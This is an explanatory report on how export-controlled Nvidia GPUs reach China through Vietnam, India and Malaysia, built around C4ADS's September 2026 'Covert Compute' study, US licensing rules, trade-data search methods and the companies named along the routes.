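# How restricted Nvidia chips reach China through Southeast Asia: the routes C4ADS mapped in September 2026

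## Which Nvidia chips are restricted, and when does shipping them through a third country break US law?

Companies train and run modern AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The US company Nvidia designs the ones in greatest demand. Since 2022 the US government has required a licence to send the most powerful of them to China, arguing that they would help modernise China's military. C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, uses public records to investigate how the chips still get there. Its paper *Covert Compute* (2026) traces 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about US$13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

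C4ADS classifies those shipments as "diversion and/or transshipment". Transshipment is the ordinary practice of sending goods through an intermediate country, while diversion means sending controlled goods somewhere other than their declared or permitted destination, which can be a crime. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the hardware and of the US rules in force on the day it shipped.

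### From card to server

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs come in several forms. The simplest is a card that fits in a rucksack and slots into an ordinary server. For heavier work, Nvidia mounts eight GPUs on one baseboard and connects them with fast links so they can work as a single machine. A server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo then adds processors, memory, cooling and networking. Most restricted chips travel inside these finished AI servers, which can weigh well over 100 kilograms.

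A purchase contract or customs entry may therefore name a server without mentioning the GPUs inside it. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract at Peking University Health Science Centre that combined an Nvidia network switch, a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server in a single lot for "medical AI". C4ADS notes that US controls also cover networking hardware like this switch, because fast connections between chips multiply their computing power.

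A restricted chip is still controlled when it is built into a larger product. During the consultation on the first rules, one commenter asked to exempt computers that contain only one restricted chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge, refused in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) because buyers could have used such computers to avoid the controls on the chips.

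### How the rules define a restricted chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, defines restricted chips by performance rather than product name. Since October 2023 its main measure has been "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The most tightly controlled class begins at 4,800. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, barely qualifies, with a score just under 5,000.

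| Chip | Generation | Approximate TPP | Direct sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 5,000 | Licence needed since August 2022; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H100 | Hopper | 15,800 | As for the A100 |
| H200 | Hopper, with more memory | 15,800 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 36,000 or more | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
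| A800, H800 | Ampere and Hopper, with slower links for China | 5,000 and 15,800 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | Hopper, weakened for China | 2,400 | No licence needed until April 2025; US reopened sales in July 2025 |

### The China rules, 2022 to 2026

The first restriction came on 26 August 2022, when the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100, the H100 or any system containing them to China, including Hong Kong, according to a timeline by Burke and Benson of the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus. On 7 October BIS issued a general rule to the same effect.

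That rule applied only to chips that combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept the performance and slowed the links to make the A800, which went on sale in China in late 2022. The H800 followed in March 2023, and Nvidia soon counted the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the H800's users.

On 17 October 2023, BIS issued a rule that closed the gap. The rule replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density (performance relative to chip area), so that buyers could not just combine more small chips. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to more than forty other countries, citing transshipment and diversion by Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, but the US government applied it to Nvidia's main data-centre chips in October.

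Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which scored low enough on TPP to escape the new rule but kept high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which the company expected to result in charges of $5.5 billion. Washington reversed course in July, but Beijing restricted H20 imports itself.

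The largest relaxation concerned a much stronger chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Before that they had worked from a "presumption of denial", which means that they start from refusal. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

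- US customers will not wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive;
- an independent US laboratory will test the chips before export;
- the Chinese recipient will screen remote users.

The US testing requirement is also meant to raise revenue, because chips made in Taiwan incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States for testing (Tang and Tran, 2026). Their paper, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, also cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, which gives some idea of how much the performance limit on exports to China rose. The cap on H200 exports, set at half of US sales, allowed up to about 890,000 GPUs, according to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

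Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

In December 2026, the B200, the rest of the Blackwell family and anything more powerful remain effectively barred from China. Exporting them there requires a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse. Hopper chips can be legally exported to China under licence, but Nvidia is not supplying them.

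The January 2026 rule relaxed restrictions only on exports from the United States. A re-export, the shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another, still faces the presumption of denial if it is going to China, even when the chip is an ageing A100. This includes shipments from Southeast Asia. The shipments C4ADS traced all moved between 2023 and 2025, before the relaxation.

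### Why a sale to Malaysia can be lawful and the next leg unlawful

US jurisdiction over these chips extends beyond the US border. Many of them never enter the United States, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's high-end processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* claims jurisdiction over all US-origin items "wherever located". Through the foreign direct product rule, it also covers advanced chips that foreign factories make with specified US technology, or with equipment derived from it. An H100 made in Taiwan and installed in a server assembled outside the United States can therefore need US permission to go from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong.

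Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it. Suppose that in early 2024 a reseller supplies an H100 server to a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia is not on the list of destinations that need a licence, so the sale is lawful without one. Six months later the cloud company ships the server to Hong Kong. That is a re-export to China and needs a licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse. If the company ships the server without one, it breaks US law.

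If the server was instead meant for Hong Kong from the start, the stop in Malaysia has no legal effect, and the first leg also needed a licence for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats an export that will pass through other countries as an export to its final destination, and it applies the same test to re-exports. How much the original seller must have known to share the blame is a separate legal question, and a hard one for enforcers.

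Whether a licence is needed can also depend on who owns the buyer. BIS extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies after seeing credible reports that the companies were buying chips through them. From November 2023, a Malaysian subsidiary of a company headquartered in China needed a licence for the same server, even if the server would stay in Malaysia, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

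These restrictions are US law. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers there can advertise fairly openly.

### Transshipment, diversion and remote access

A server shipped from Taiwan through the port of Singapore to a data centre in Malaysia has been transshipped. This breaks no rules if the shipping papers name Malaysia as the destination and the server stays there. A billing address in Singapore is poor evidence that chips pass through the country. Burke and Benson quote Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, in which customers billed in Singapore made up 18 per cent of revenue while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 per cent.

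Diversion means sending goods to a different place or user from the one declared to the seller or licensing authority. For example, a reseller diverts a server if it names a Malaysian company as the end user (the organisation that will install and use the chips) and then sends the server to Shenzhen. US prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of doing this on a large scale through an intermediary company, but have not secured any convictions.

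A customs entry is better evidence that goods moved than that they were diverted, because it does not show what the buyer promised the seller. An entry that records a restricted GPU arriving in Hong Kong is still strong grounds for suspicion, because someone needed a licence to ship it there, regardless of the paperwork earlier in the chain.

Remote access lets a Chinese company rent time on GPUs in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, without any shipment to China. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* describes this use of Malaysian cloud capacity, and The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips it cannot buy* called such rentals "perfectly legal" in August 2026. Epoch AI says more cautiously that US rules generally permitted them, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists. Tang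 and Tran explain that rentals are difficult to regulate because regulators built their system around discrete objects that cross borders, and would have to supervise the continuing use of rented computing power.

Remote access can also be an innocent explanation for a large import of GPUs by a Malaysian company with Chinese customers. The company might be keeping the GPUs in Malaysia and renting them out as advertised. An investigator has to rule this out before concluding that the import was the first step in a diversion.

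### Licence status by country, 2023 to 2025

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D contains countries of concern, with subgroups for national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Countries in groups A:5 and A:6 receive more favourable treatment. The October 2023 rule required a licence for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. Applying that rule to the groups at the start of 2024 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) gives the following results for A100-class and H100-class chips.

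| Destination | Group | Was a licence needed to send the chips there? |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | D:1 and D:3 | Not before the October 2023 rule took effect that November; yes afterwards |
| India | A:5 | No |
| Malaysia | B only | No |
| Singapore | A:6 | No |
| Hong Kong | No entry of its own; treated as China | Yes, throughout |

The three "no" answers assume an ordinary local buyer. They do not apply to anyone on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods, or, after November 2023, to companies headquartered in China.

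Vietnam's legal position differed from Malaysia's for most of the period, although accounts of the trade tend to mention the two together. The 2023 rule applied to Vietnam because it was listed in D:1 and not in A:5 or A:6, either of which would have exempted it. A list of the affected countries published by Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, includes Vietnam and leaves out India, Malaysia and Singapore.

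The requirement allowed exports with a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would approve applications for Vietnamese buyers without a Chinese parent. In April 2024 BIS also set out a licence exception that let exporters send specified items to D:1 and D:4 countries without notifying it. The exception covered weaker chips and some products not meant for data centres, but not the A100 or H100.

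Hong Kong has no entry because BIS stopped treating it as a separate destination in December 2020. Burke and Benson record that the US government let Nvidia keep handling A100 and H100 orders through its own Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. Any shipment recorded in the first eight months of 2023 could in principle have been part of this authorised traffic, though the permission would not have covered a trader unrelated to Nvidia.

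India, Malaysia and Singapore nearly lost their licence-free status. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set national limits on chip purchases for all but a small group of allies. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law briefing by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 7 May the Trump administration confirmed that it would not implement the rule, so the limits never took practical effect. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which sets out the current country groups, still listed Vietnam in Group D, but not India, Malaysia or Singapore. US guidance of May 2026 and a rule of November 2026 have changed other parts of the export controls.

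The number of US licences needed to send H100 servers to Hong Kong in 2024 depended on the route. If the servers came through Malaysia, the first leg may have been lawful, with only the licence for Hong Kong missing. If they came through Vietnam, bringing them into that country also required a licence. Either nobody obtained one, or BIS approved a sale to a Vietnamese buyer who then sent the servers on. Trade records alone are not enough to tell which happened, and outsiders have little chance of checking because US law generally requires BIS to keep licensing information about individual companies confidential.

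## What did C4ADS find, and how did it find it?

C4ADS (2026) published *Covert Compute*, by Mishel Kondi, on 9 September. The group specialises in tracing dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2024 it searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for restricted Nvidia chips, as part of an investigation with The New York Times. *Covert Compute* combines procurement records with trade data and corporate records. Each kind of source led Kondi to a different pathway by which chips "likely reach Chinese end users".

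| Pathway | Main source | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes | Chinese government procurement records | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips, worth US$1.7 million |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | Trade data | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, worth about US$13.4 million |
| Ownership of Megaspeed, an importer of Nvidia hardware | Corporate records | Imports from 2022 to 2025 | Owners who may have ties to China |

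Press reports say Megaspeed imported US$4.6 billion worth of hardware into Southeast Asia. That figure is much larger than the other two sums but isn't comparable with them, because it counts imports into the region. C4ADS does not claim to have found that hardware in China.

### The university purchases

C4ADS had released the university figures two months earlier in a fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. The contracts date from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, and the 56 chips cost 11,942,350 renminbi in total, or about US$30,000 each. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing, and they often bought the chips as part of much larger orders. Many of the sellers were regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

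One buyer was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute under the industry ministry. It bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform", according to the contract. C4ADS traced the supplier, Unigroup Guoxin, to a state-linked technology group and found that the supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor in June 2026.

Some of the fact sheet's other examples are weaker. Shanghai Maritime University had asked for bids on two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded a contract. The entry for Minzu University of China lists a facial recognition server but no specific chip. C4ADS does not state which of its examples count towards the 56.

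A contract also doesn't show when the chip entered China. Nvidia could once sell A100s and A800s there without a licence, so a reseller might have supplied some of these chips from old stock. Old stock would be a much less likely source for an H200 in a 2025 contract, because Nvidia did not start shipping that model until 2024.

Costello (2026), of the business-intelligence company WireScreen, found the same kind of purchase when analysing more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records, and identified 374 companies in the supply network. The two studies are not fully independent, since C4ADS used WireScreen's data to identify some of the links between companies.

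Purchases continued after the period C4ADS studied. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has deep ties to the Chinese military and is on a US export blacklist, bought H200s, according to *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). It paid 874,700 yuan (about US$123,000) for two, according to a copy of the story headed *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). A week later CNN, quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years.

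Nvidia was shipping some Hopper chips to China under licence that autumn, so the two H200s may have entered the country legally. Even then, a licence for an ordinary Chinese customer would not cover a blacklisted university.

### The 50 shipments

C4ADS calls its second pathway "Southeast Asian Trade Networks", although it includes India, which is in South Asia. The published summary gives totals for the 50 shipments but doesn't break them down by country, year, chip model or company. It is unclear, then, whether one country accounts for most of the trade, or how many of the Vietnamese shipments came after the US began requiring licences for Vietnam in November 2023. C4ADS reports "a consistent pattern of chip movement", but the totals alone can't confirm or contradict this.

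A smaller investigation shows more clearly what the individual records look like. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigations group, used export data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth US$642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. On the Vietnamese route, one company sent consignments of eight and sixteen A100s to Hong Kong in July and October 2024. On the Malaysian route, a logistics firm sent two consignments by air to a buyer in Chengdu in February and March 2025.

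### What a shipping record contains

This kind of trade data comes from customs declarations, which exporters or importers file when goods cross a border, and bills of lading, which carriers issue to list the cargo and the parties. Some governments release or sell these records, and commercial databases collect them and make them searchable. Panjiva is one of the best known. Its fields include names and addresses, cargo description, weight, value and tariff code, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data*.

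| Field | What the filer enters | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter (or shipper) | The company sending the goods | It may be a freight forwarder, a logistics company acting for an unnamed seller |
| Consignee | The company receiving the goods | It may be a trader who will sell them on |
| Description | The goods, in the filer's own words | The words may be vague, mistaken or false |
| Value | The declared price | The filer may understate it, or include other goods |
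| Date | The day of shipment or customs clearance | The parties may have agreed the sale months earlier |
| Tariff code | The goods' category in an international classification | Categories are broad, so an H100 and a cheap gaming card can share one |

The tariff code is little help in finding restricted chips, although customs officers and statisticians rely on it more than any other field. Governments designed the codes for charging duty and counting trade. The codes group computer parts by type, whereas US export controls depend on performance, so an investigator looking for H100s has to read the description of the goods.

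Not every record has every field. Panjiva's *Shipment Attributes* notes that the data depend on the source, and Bellingcat's *ImportGenius*, a guide to a rival database, says only that a record will include "at least one of the parties involved in the transaction". If the record doesn't name the consignee, an investigator may know that GPUs left Vietnam for Hong Kong but not who was due to receive them.

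Coverage varies by country too. Most countries that publish bill-of-lading information include every mode of transport, according to IHS Markit, but the United States releases records for sea freight only. This is a serious gap for chips, which are light and expensive enough to ship by air. Descartes Datamyne's *Asia & Australasia Coverage* lists India and Vietnam among the countries whose shipments it tracks, but not Singapore or Thailand. The list is not exhaustive, and C4ADS may have used a different supplier, but the countries that appear in a study like this still depend partly on whose records are for sale.

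### Searching for chips by name

C4ADS tallied only chips "explicitly mentioned" in the documents. Its summary does not list the search terms, but a search of this kind generally works as follows:

1. Take the export records of a transit country and keep those with a destination in Hong Kong or mainland China.
2. Search the descriptions for the names of restricted chips, such as A100, H100 and H200, and for servers known to contain them.
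3. Read each match and discard the ones that refer to something else.
4. Look up the exporter in the same country's import records, to see whether it had earlier brought in the same kind of goods.
5. Compare the date and destination with the US rules then in force.

The fourth step links an export, such as a shipment from Vietnam to Hong Kong, to an earlier import of the chips. The export alone doesn't show that the chips came from another country. That is fairly safe to assume, since neither Vietnam nor Malaysia makes Nvidia GPUs, but an import record also gives the supplier and the date.

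A search by name will miss any goods that the filer did not name. An exporter can truthfully write "server" or "computer parts". In the WireScreen records, Chinese military units sometimes named the Nvidia chip they wanted, but in other cases researchers had to recognise it from the listed specifications, according to Tom's Hardware. False labels can also hide chips from a search. US prosecutors accuse one group of relabelling H100s and H200s with a fictional brand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two more perps apprehended over smuggling of $160 million of Nvidia chips*. One man has pleaded guilty to similar charges, while the two arrested more recently have only been accused.

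A search can also include shipments that it should not. Chip names are short, so a careless search for "A100" would also return Nvidia's RTX A1000, a modest workstation card. A description may mention an H100 because the box contains a cooling part for one. Even a genuine H100 could be on its way to a repair centre. And some shipments to Hong Kong before September 2023 could be Nvidia's own authorised ones.

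The two Malaysian consignments that All Eyes on Wagner found show how much judgement the third step can require. One description, "A100 GPU baseboard", is clear. The other, "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", matches no real product, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand and the H100 is a data-centre chip. The description doesn't establish whether the box held an H100 or a gaming card. All Eyes on Wagner suspects deliberate obfuscation, but someone trying to hide an H100 would be unlikely to write "H100" on the form, and a clerk who knew GeForce as the name of Nvidia's graphics cards could have written the description by mistake.

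The count could also include the same chips twice. All Eyes on Wagner found that an Indian company sent A100s to several Malaysian companies in 2024. If some of those chips later went to China, they would appear in the records once as an Indian export and again as a Malaysian one. Counting only the final leg into Hong Kong or mainland China would avoid this. C4ADS's summary describes the 50 shipments as going "through" the three countries "to Hong Kong and China", which suggests but doesn't confirm that it counted only final legs.

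### What US$268,000 buys

US$13.4 million across 50 shipments is an average of US$268,000 each. For comparison, an American company bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for US$10.8 million in October 2024, according to court documents reported by The Wire China. That is US$180,000 for a board that holds up to eight GPUs, or US$22,500 per GPU if the boards were full. The average shipment value would cover one full board at that price, with US$88,000 left for the processors, memory and other parts of a server.

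The Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (July 2025) that a ready-built rack with eight B200s sold in China for 3 to 3.5 million renminbi, or up to US$489,000. This was about 50 per cent more than similar products cost in the United States.

| Basis for the price | Approximate price per chip | Chips for US$268,000 | Chips for US$13.4 million |
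|---|---|---|---|
| H100 baseboards sold in the US, October 2024 | US$22,500 | 12 | 600 |
| Average of the university contracts, 2025–26 | US$30,000 | 9 | 440 |
| B200 rack sold in China, July 2025 | US$52,000–61,000 | 4 or 5 | 220–260 |
| H200s sold to Northwestern Polytechnical University, October 2026 | US$61,500 | 4 | 220 |

So the 50 shipments probably held a few hundred chips. The number could be higher if many were A100s, which are older and less powerful, or if exporters declared less than the goods were worth. It would be lower if the declared values were for whole servers, since they would then include other components.

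The average may not match any real shipment. For example, one consignment of US$5 million and 49 of about US$171,000 would produce the same figure. The six shipments that All Eyes on Wagner found averaged only US$107,000, less than half that average. This is consistent with a trade in single boards and small batches of cards. A few hundred chips would make a useful cluster for a university or a mid-sized company, but only a very small part of what a leading AI developer uses.

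### Do the figures understate the traffic?

C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips" because the government records cover only about six months and it counted only chips named in the documents. The second reason is stronger because it applies to both the university purchases and the shipments. The short period affects only the purchases, since the shipments span three years.

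C4ADS also argues that if some cases surface in public records, there must be others that do not. This is less convincing for the university purchases than for exporters in Vietnam or Malaysia. Chinese buyers break no Chinese law by buying the chips and have little reason to hide them, so procurement notices could capture a fairly large share of what public institutions buy. Exporters have a reason to keep "H100" off a form if they know that the onward shipment breaks US law.

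Court cases provide the best support for the claim. The 60 baseboards from Lenovo were worth about four-fifths as much as C4ADS's 50 shipments combined. The seller believed they were for a US customer, but after a courier collected them in North Carolina, they were flown from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. They did not pass through Vietnam, India or Malaysia, and because they left the United States by air, they would not have appeared in US public shipping records either.

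Prosecutors in a Florida case told the court that a scheme had sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That one scheme may have moved about as many chips as C4ADS found on all its routes in three years. Some of the 400 could be among the Malaysian shipments that C4ADS counted, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

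The largest case by far is still an allegation. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses a co-founder of Super Micro and two others of conspiring to divert servers to China by having a Southeast Asian company order them, supposedly for its own use. Fortune puts the alleged scheme at US$2.5 billion, nearly 190 times the value of the 50 shipments C4ADS found. In import records, the orders would have looked like normal server purchases by an ordinary company.

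False matches and double counting could have inflated C4ADS's total of US$13.4 million somewhat, but its claim is still sound because the total is far below the value of the traffic. Epoch AI has compiled evidence of diverted or missing chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s.

Nobody knows what fraction of the trade the sample represents, so the US$13.4 million cannot be scaled up to estimate the true figure. The sample is also skewed towards exporters who named the chip on the form and countries whose records C4ADS could search. Although Vietnam, India and Malaysia together account for every shipment in the study, they may not carry most of the trade.

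### From a shipment to a violation

For example, the record of sixteen A100s bound from Vietnam to Hong Kong is good evidence that a Vietnamese company declared them for export to a named consignee on a certain date. It is also decent evidence that the chips were in the boxes, because an exporter has little to gain by falsely declaring a product that attracts attention. Confirming that they arrived would require evidence from Hong Kong, such as an import record or the chips themselves.

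The evidence strongly suggests that the shipment was illegal but does not prove it. Vietnamese customs forms do not record US licences, so C4ADS and other outside researchers infer that there was no licence because one was unlikely to have been granted.

The end user is usually harder to identify. A consignee in Hong Kong may be a trading company with no data centre, and the chips may change hands several times before anyone uses them. Procurement contracts are better evidence of the end user than shipping records, because they name an institution that intends to use the chips. But the only seller they generally name is the last one. C4ADS has evidence of chips leaving transit countries and of chips arriving at universities, but its summary does not connect any particular shipment with any particular purchase.

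Intent is the hardest thing to establish, because evidence of what the exporter promised and what its supplier knew would be in contracts, end-user statements and messages, which prosecutors can demand but researchers normally cannot. C4ADS describes intent inconsistently: it titles the pathway "Diversion and/or Transshipment", which leaves the question open, but its summary calls all 50 shipments "diverted". Trade records alone support the more cautious wording.

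All Eyes on Wagner concluded that the logistics firm in Malaysia was probably acting as a freight forwarder, but could not identify the company that had supplied the GPUs. Without that name, an investigator cannot find out where the supplier bought the GPUs or what it told the seller about their destination.

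## Which companies appear along the Vietnam, India and Malaysia routes?

Investigators have found a handful of companies in trade records on these routes, including the Malaysian logistics firm United Despatch Agent Sdn Bhd. Most of the names come from All Eyes on Wagner, also called INPACT, which published its findings in May 2025. C4ADS names no exporter or consignee in its summary of the 50 shipments. It described one other company in August 2024, also without naming it.

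Some of the six shipments that All Eyes on Wagner traced may also be among C4ADS's 50, since the dates and countries fit. Nobody has shown that any of the companies in the table broke the law, and All Eyes on Wagner published no replies from the companies it named.

| Leg | Sender | Recipient | Goods | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam to Beijing | Unnamed Vietnamese company | Unnamed consignee | Servers similar to ones marked as containing restricted chips | Before August 2024 |
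| Vietnam to Hong Kong | Etron Vietnam Technologies | Elb International | 8 and 16 A100s | July and October 2024 |
| India to Malaysia | Beehive Tech Solutions, Mumbai | Neview Technology; M & S International Trade, listed with TXI Logistics | A100s | 2024 |
| Malaysia to Chengdu | United Despatch Agent | Chengdu Huo Feng Technology | "A100 GPU baseboard"; "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100" | February and March 2025 |

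All Eyes on Wagner does not explain how the consignments to Hong Kong and Chengdu add up to six shipments, or give a value for each.

### Out of Taiwan

According to All Eyes on Wagner, trade data show that Vietnam and India both imported A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan. Most likely, the Singapore branch was the seller on paper and the goods left from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. This finding is about whole countries, so it does not show who bought the A100s that Etron Vietnam later sent to Hong Kong, or when they arrived.

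A Singapore invoice also does not suggest that Nvidia knew where the chips would end up. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, a New York Times investigation by Swanson and Fu, found no evidence that the banned chips on sale in Chinese markets had come directly from Nvidia. In response, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said in August 2024 that the company complied with US export controls and expected its customers to do the same, but could not track products after selling them.

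The Economist put Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia at US$3.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in the whole of 2024, with almost US$2 billion in March alone. The six shipments that All Eyes on Wagner found were worth US$642,060, or about one part in 5,600 of that quarter's trade. Such shipments are hard to identify among the imports, because almost any import could be for a Malaysian data centre. It is easier to start with an export to China and work backwards.

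### Vietnam

C4ADS found a Vietnamese company, which it did not name, while helping The New York Times look for restricted chips in China. The company appeared to be importing data-centre servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips, and trade records indicated that it had also sent "similar server hardware" to a consignee in Beijing. The same project identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese buyers of restricted chips, some of them on the Entity List. C4ADS did not report a link between those buyers and the Vietnamese company.

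The import records suggest that the company had access to the right hardware, but the "similar" servers in Beijing could have been the same model with weaker GPUs, or with none. C4ADS also gave no dates, so it is unclear whether the imports came before or after the US began requiring licences for Vietnam.

In the other Vietnamese case, the sender and recipient are both named. Etron Vietnam sent two shipments to Elb International, a company founded in 2019. The first held enough chips to fill one typical AI server, and the second held enough for two more.

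All Eyes on Wagner relied on a press article for its claim that Elb was a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron, an electronics manufacturer listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange. The company's filings confirm this. Its 2024 annual report, 易德龙's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), lists both Etron Vietnam and Elb (written as ELB) as subsidiaries. A stock-exchange notice from autumn 2025, 易德龙's *关于为香港全资子公司实施增资的公告* (2025), puts the parent's stake in ELB at 100 per cent. The A100s therefore moved between two companies in the same Chinese group.

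All Eyes on Wagner describes this as Chinese firms using their regional footholds "to funnel restricted AI components back into China". A foreign affiliate would be well placed to do that because it can buy under a local name and address, then send the goods on as an internal transfer, with no outside customer to ask questions. A lawyer who advises companies in the region told The Economist that Chinese firms could get restricted chips fairly easily by setting up local subsidiaries.

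The filings also suggest a more ordinary explanation. Suzhou Etron is a contract manufacturer that builds electronics for other brands. Its communications business makes network servers and GPU modules, and by the end of 2024 its Vietnamese factory was mass-producing server motherboards and assembling complete servers. A factory like that could handle a customer's A100s, keep a set for testing, or return faulty ones.

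Etron Vietnam doesn't look like a front company. In 2024 it had revenue of 41.5 million yuan (about US$5.8 million) and lost 14.6 million yuan. ELB had revenue of 380 million yuan (about US$53 million), so even if the entire US$642,060 had gone through ELB, it would have been only about 1 per cent of the company's sales for the year.

The group's server business has grown since. Revenue from communications products rose 41 per cent in 2025, to 520 million yuan, and the company enlarged its Vietnamese factory by 10,000 square metres, according to its next annual report, 易德龙's *2025 年年度报告* (2026). It also delivered small batches of GPU servers, a business it described as still in its early stages and part of China's effort to replace foreign products. Those orders came after the shipments to Hong Kong, so they do not explain those shipments.

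The direction of travel, from the Vietnamese factory to ELB, is harder to explain as routine manufacturing. ELB buys components for the group, and a purchasing company normally sends parts to a factory rather than receiving them from one. But ELB also sells products and pays for outsourced processing, so it could have been the buyer on paper of something the factory had assembled or tested. The customs description alone isn't enough to tell whether that happened, though a work order or repair record might be.

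Sending the chips to Hong Kong would have required a US licence even if there was an ordinary business reason, since the rules make no general exception for transfers between companies in the same group. BIS was also unlikely to license A100s for the Vietnamese factory after November 2023, because Etron Vietnam had a Chinese parent. Suzhou Etron or one of its customers may have held licences that are not public, and the chips may have entered Vietnam before the rule took effect. If neither is true, the shipments would have broken US law even if the A100s were only test equipment.

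### India

The evidence is thinnest for India. Beehive Tech Solutions, the Mumbai company that All Eyes on Wagner found supplying A100s to Malaysia, appears to have acted as a reseller.

Unlike a forwarder, a reseller owns the goods for a time and chooses the next buyer. Each resale also takes the chips another step away from the first buyer and whatever it promised the manufacturer. If Beehive's supplier asked who the end user was, Beehive may have given a truthful answer that was out of date a few months later.

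Nothing about the sale was unlawful on its face, since an ordinary Malaysian buyer needed no US licence for A100s in 2024.

All Eyes on Wagner names one buyer as Neview Technology Company Limited. Private companies in Malaysia normally end their names in "Sdn Bhd", so Neview may be a foreign company that took delivery there. The entry for the other buyer combines the names of a trading company, M & S International Trade, and a logistics company, TXI Logistics. TXI may have received the goods on the trader's behalf, in which case its address would be little evidence of where the chips were going to be used.

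All Eyes on Wagner mentions Beehive because it could not identify the supplier of the chips that United Despatch Agent later sent to Chengdu. The connection is circumstantial. A100s entered Malaysia from India in 2024 and an A100 board left Malaysia for China in early 2025, but no record links the two. Malaysia was importing so many GPUs from Taiwan that the board could easily have come from another source.

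In a much larger case that went in the opposite direction, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai reportedly sold Russian companies more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s between April and August 2024. Nover describes the sales in *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*, citing a Bloomberg analysis of trade data. *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia* (Law, 2024) identifies the seller as Shreya Life Sciences and Malaysia as the main source of its chips.

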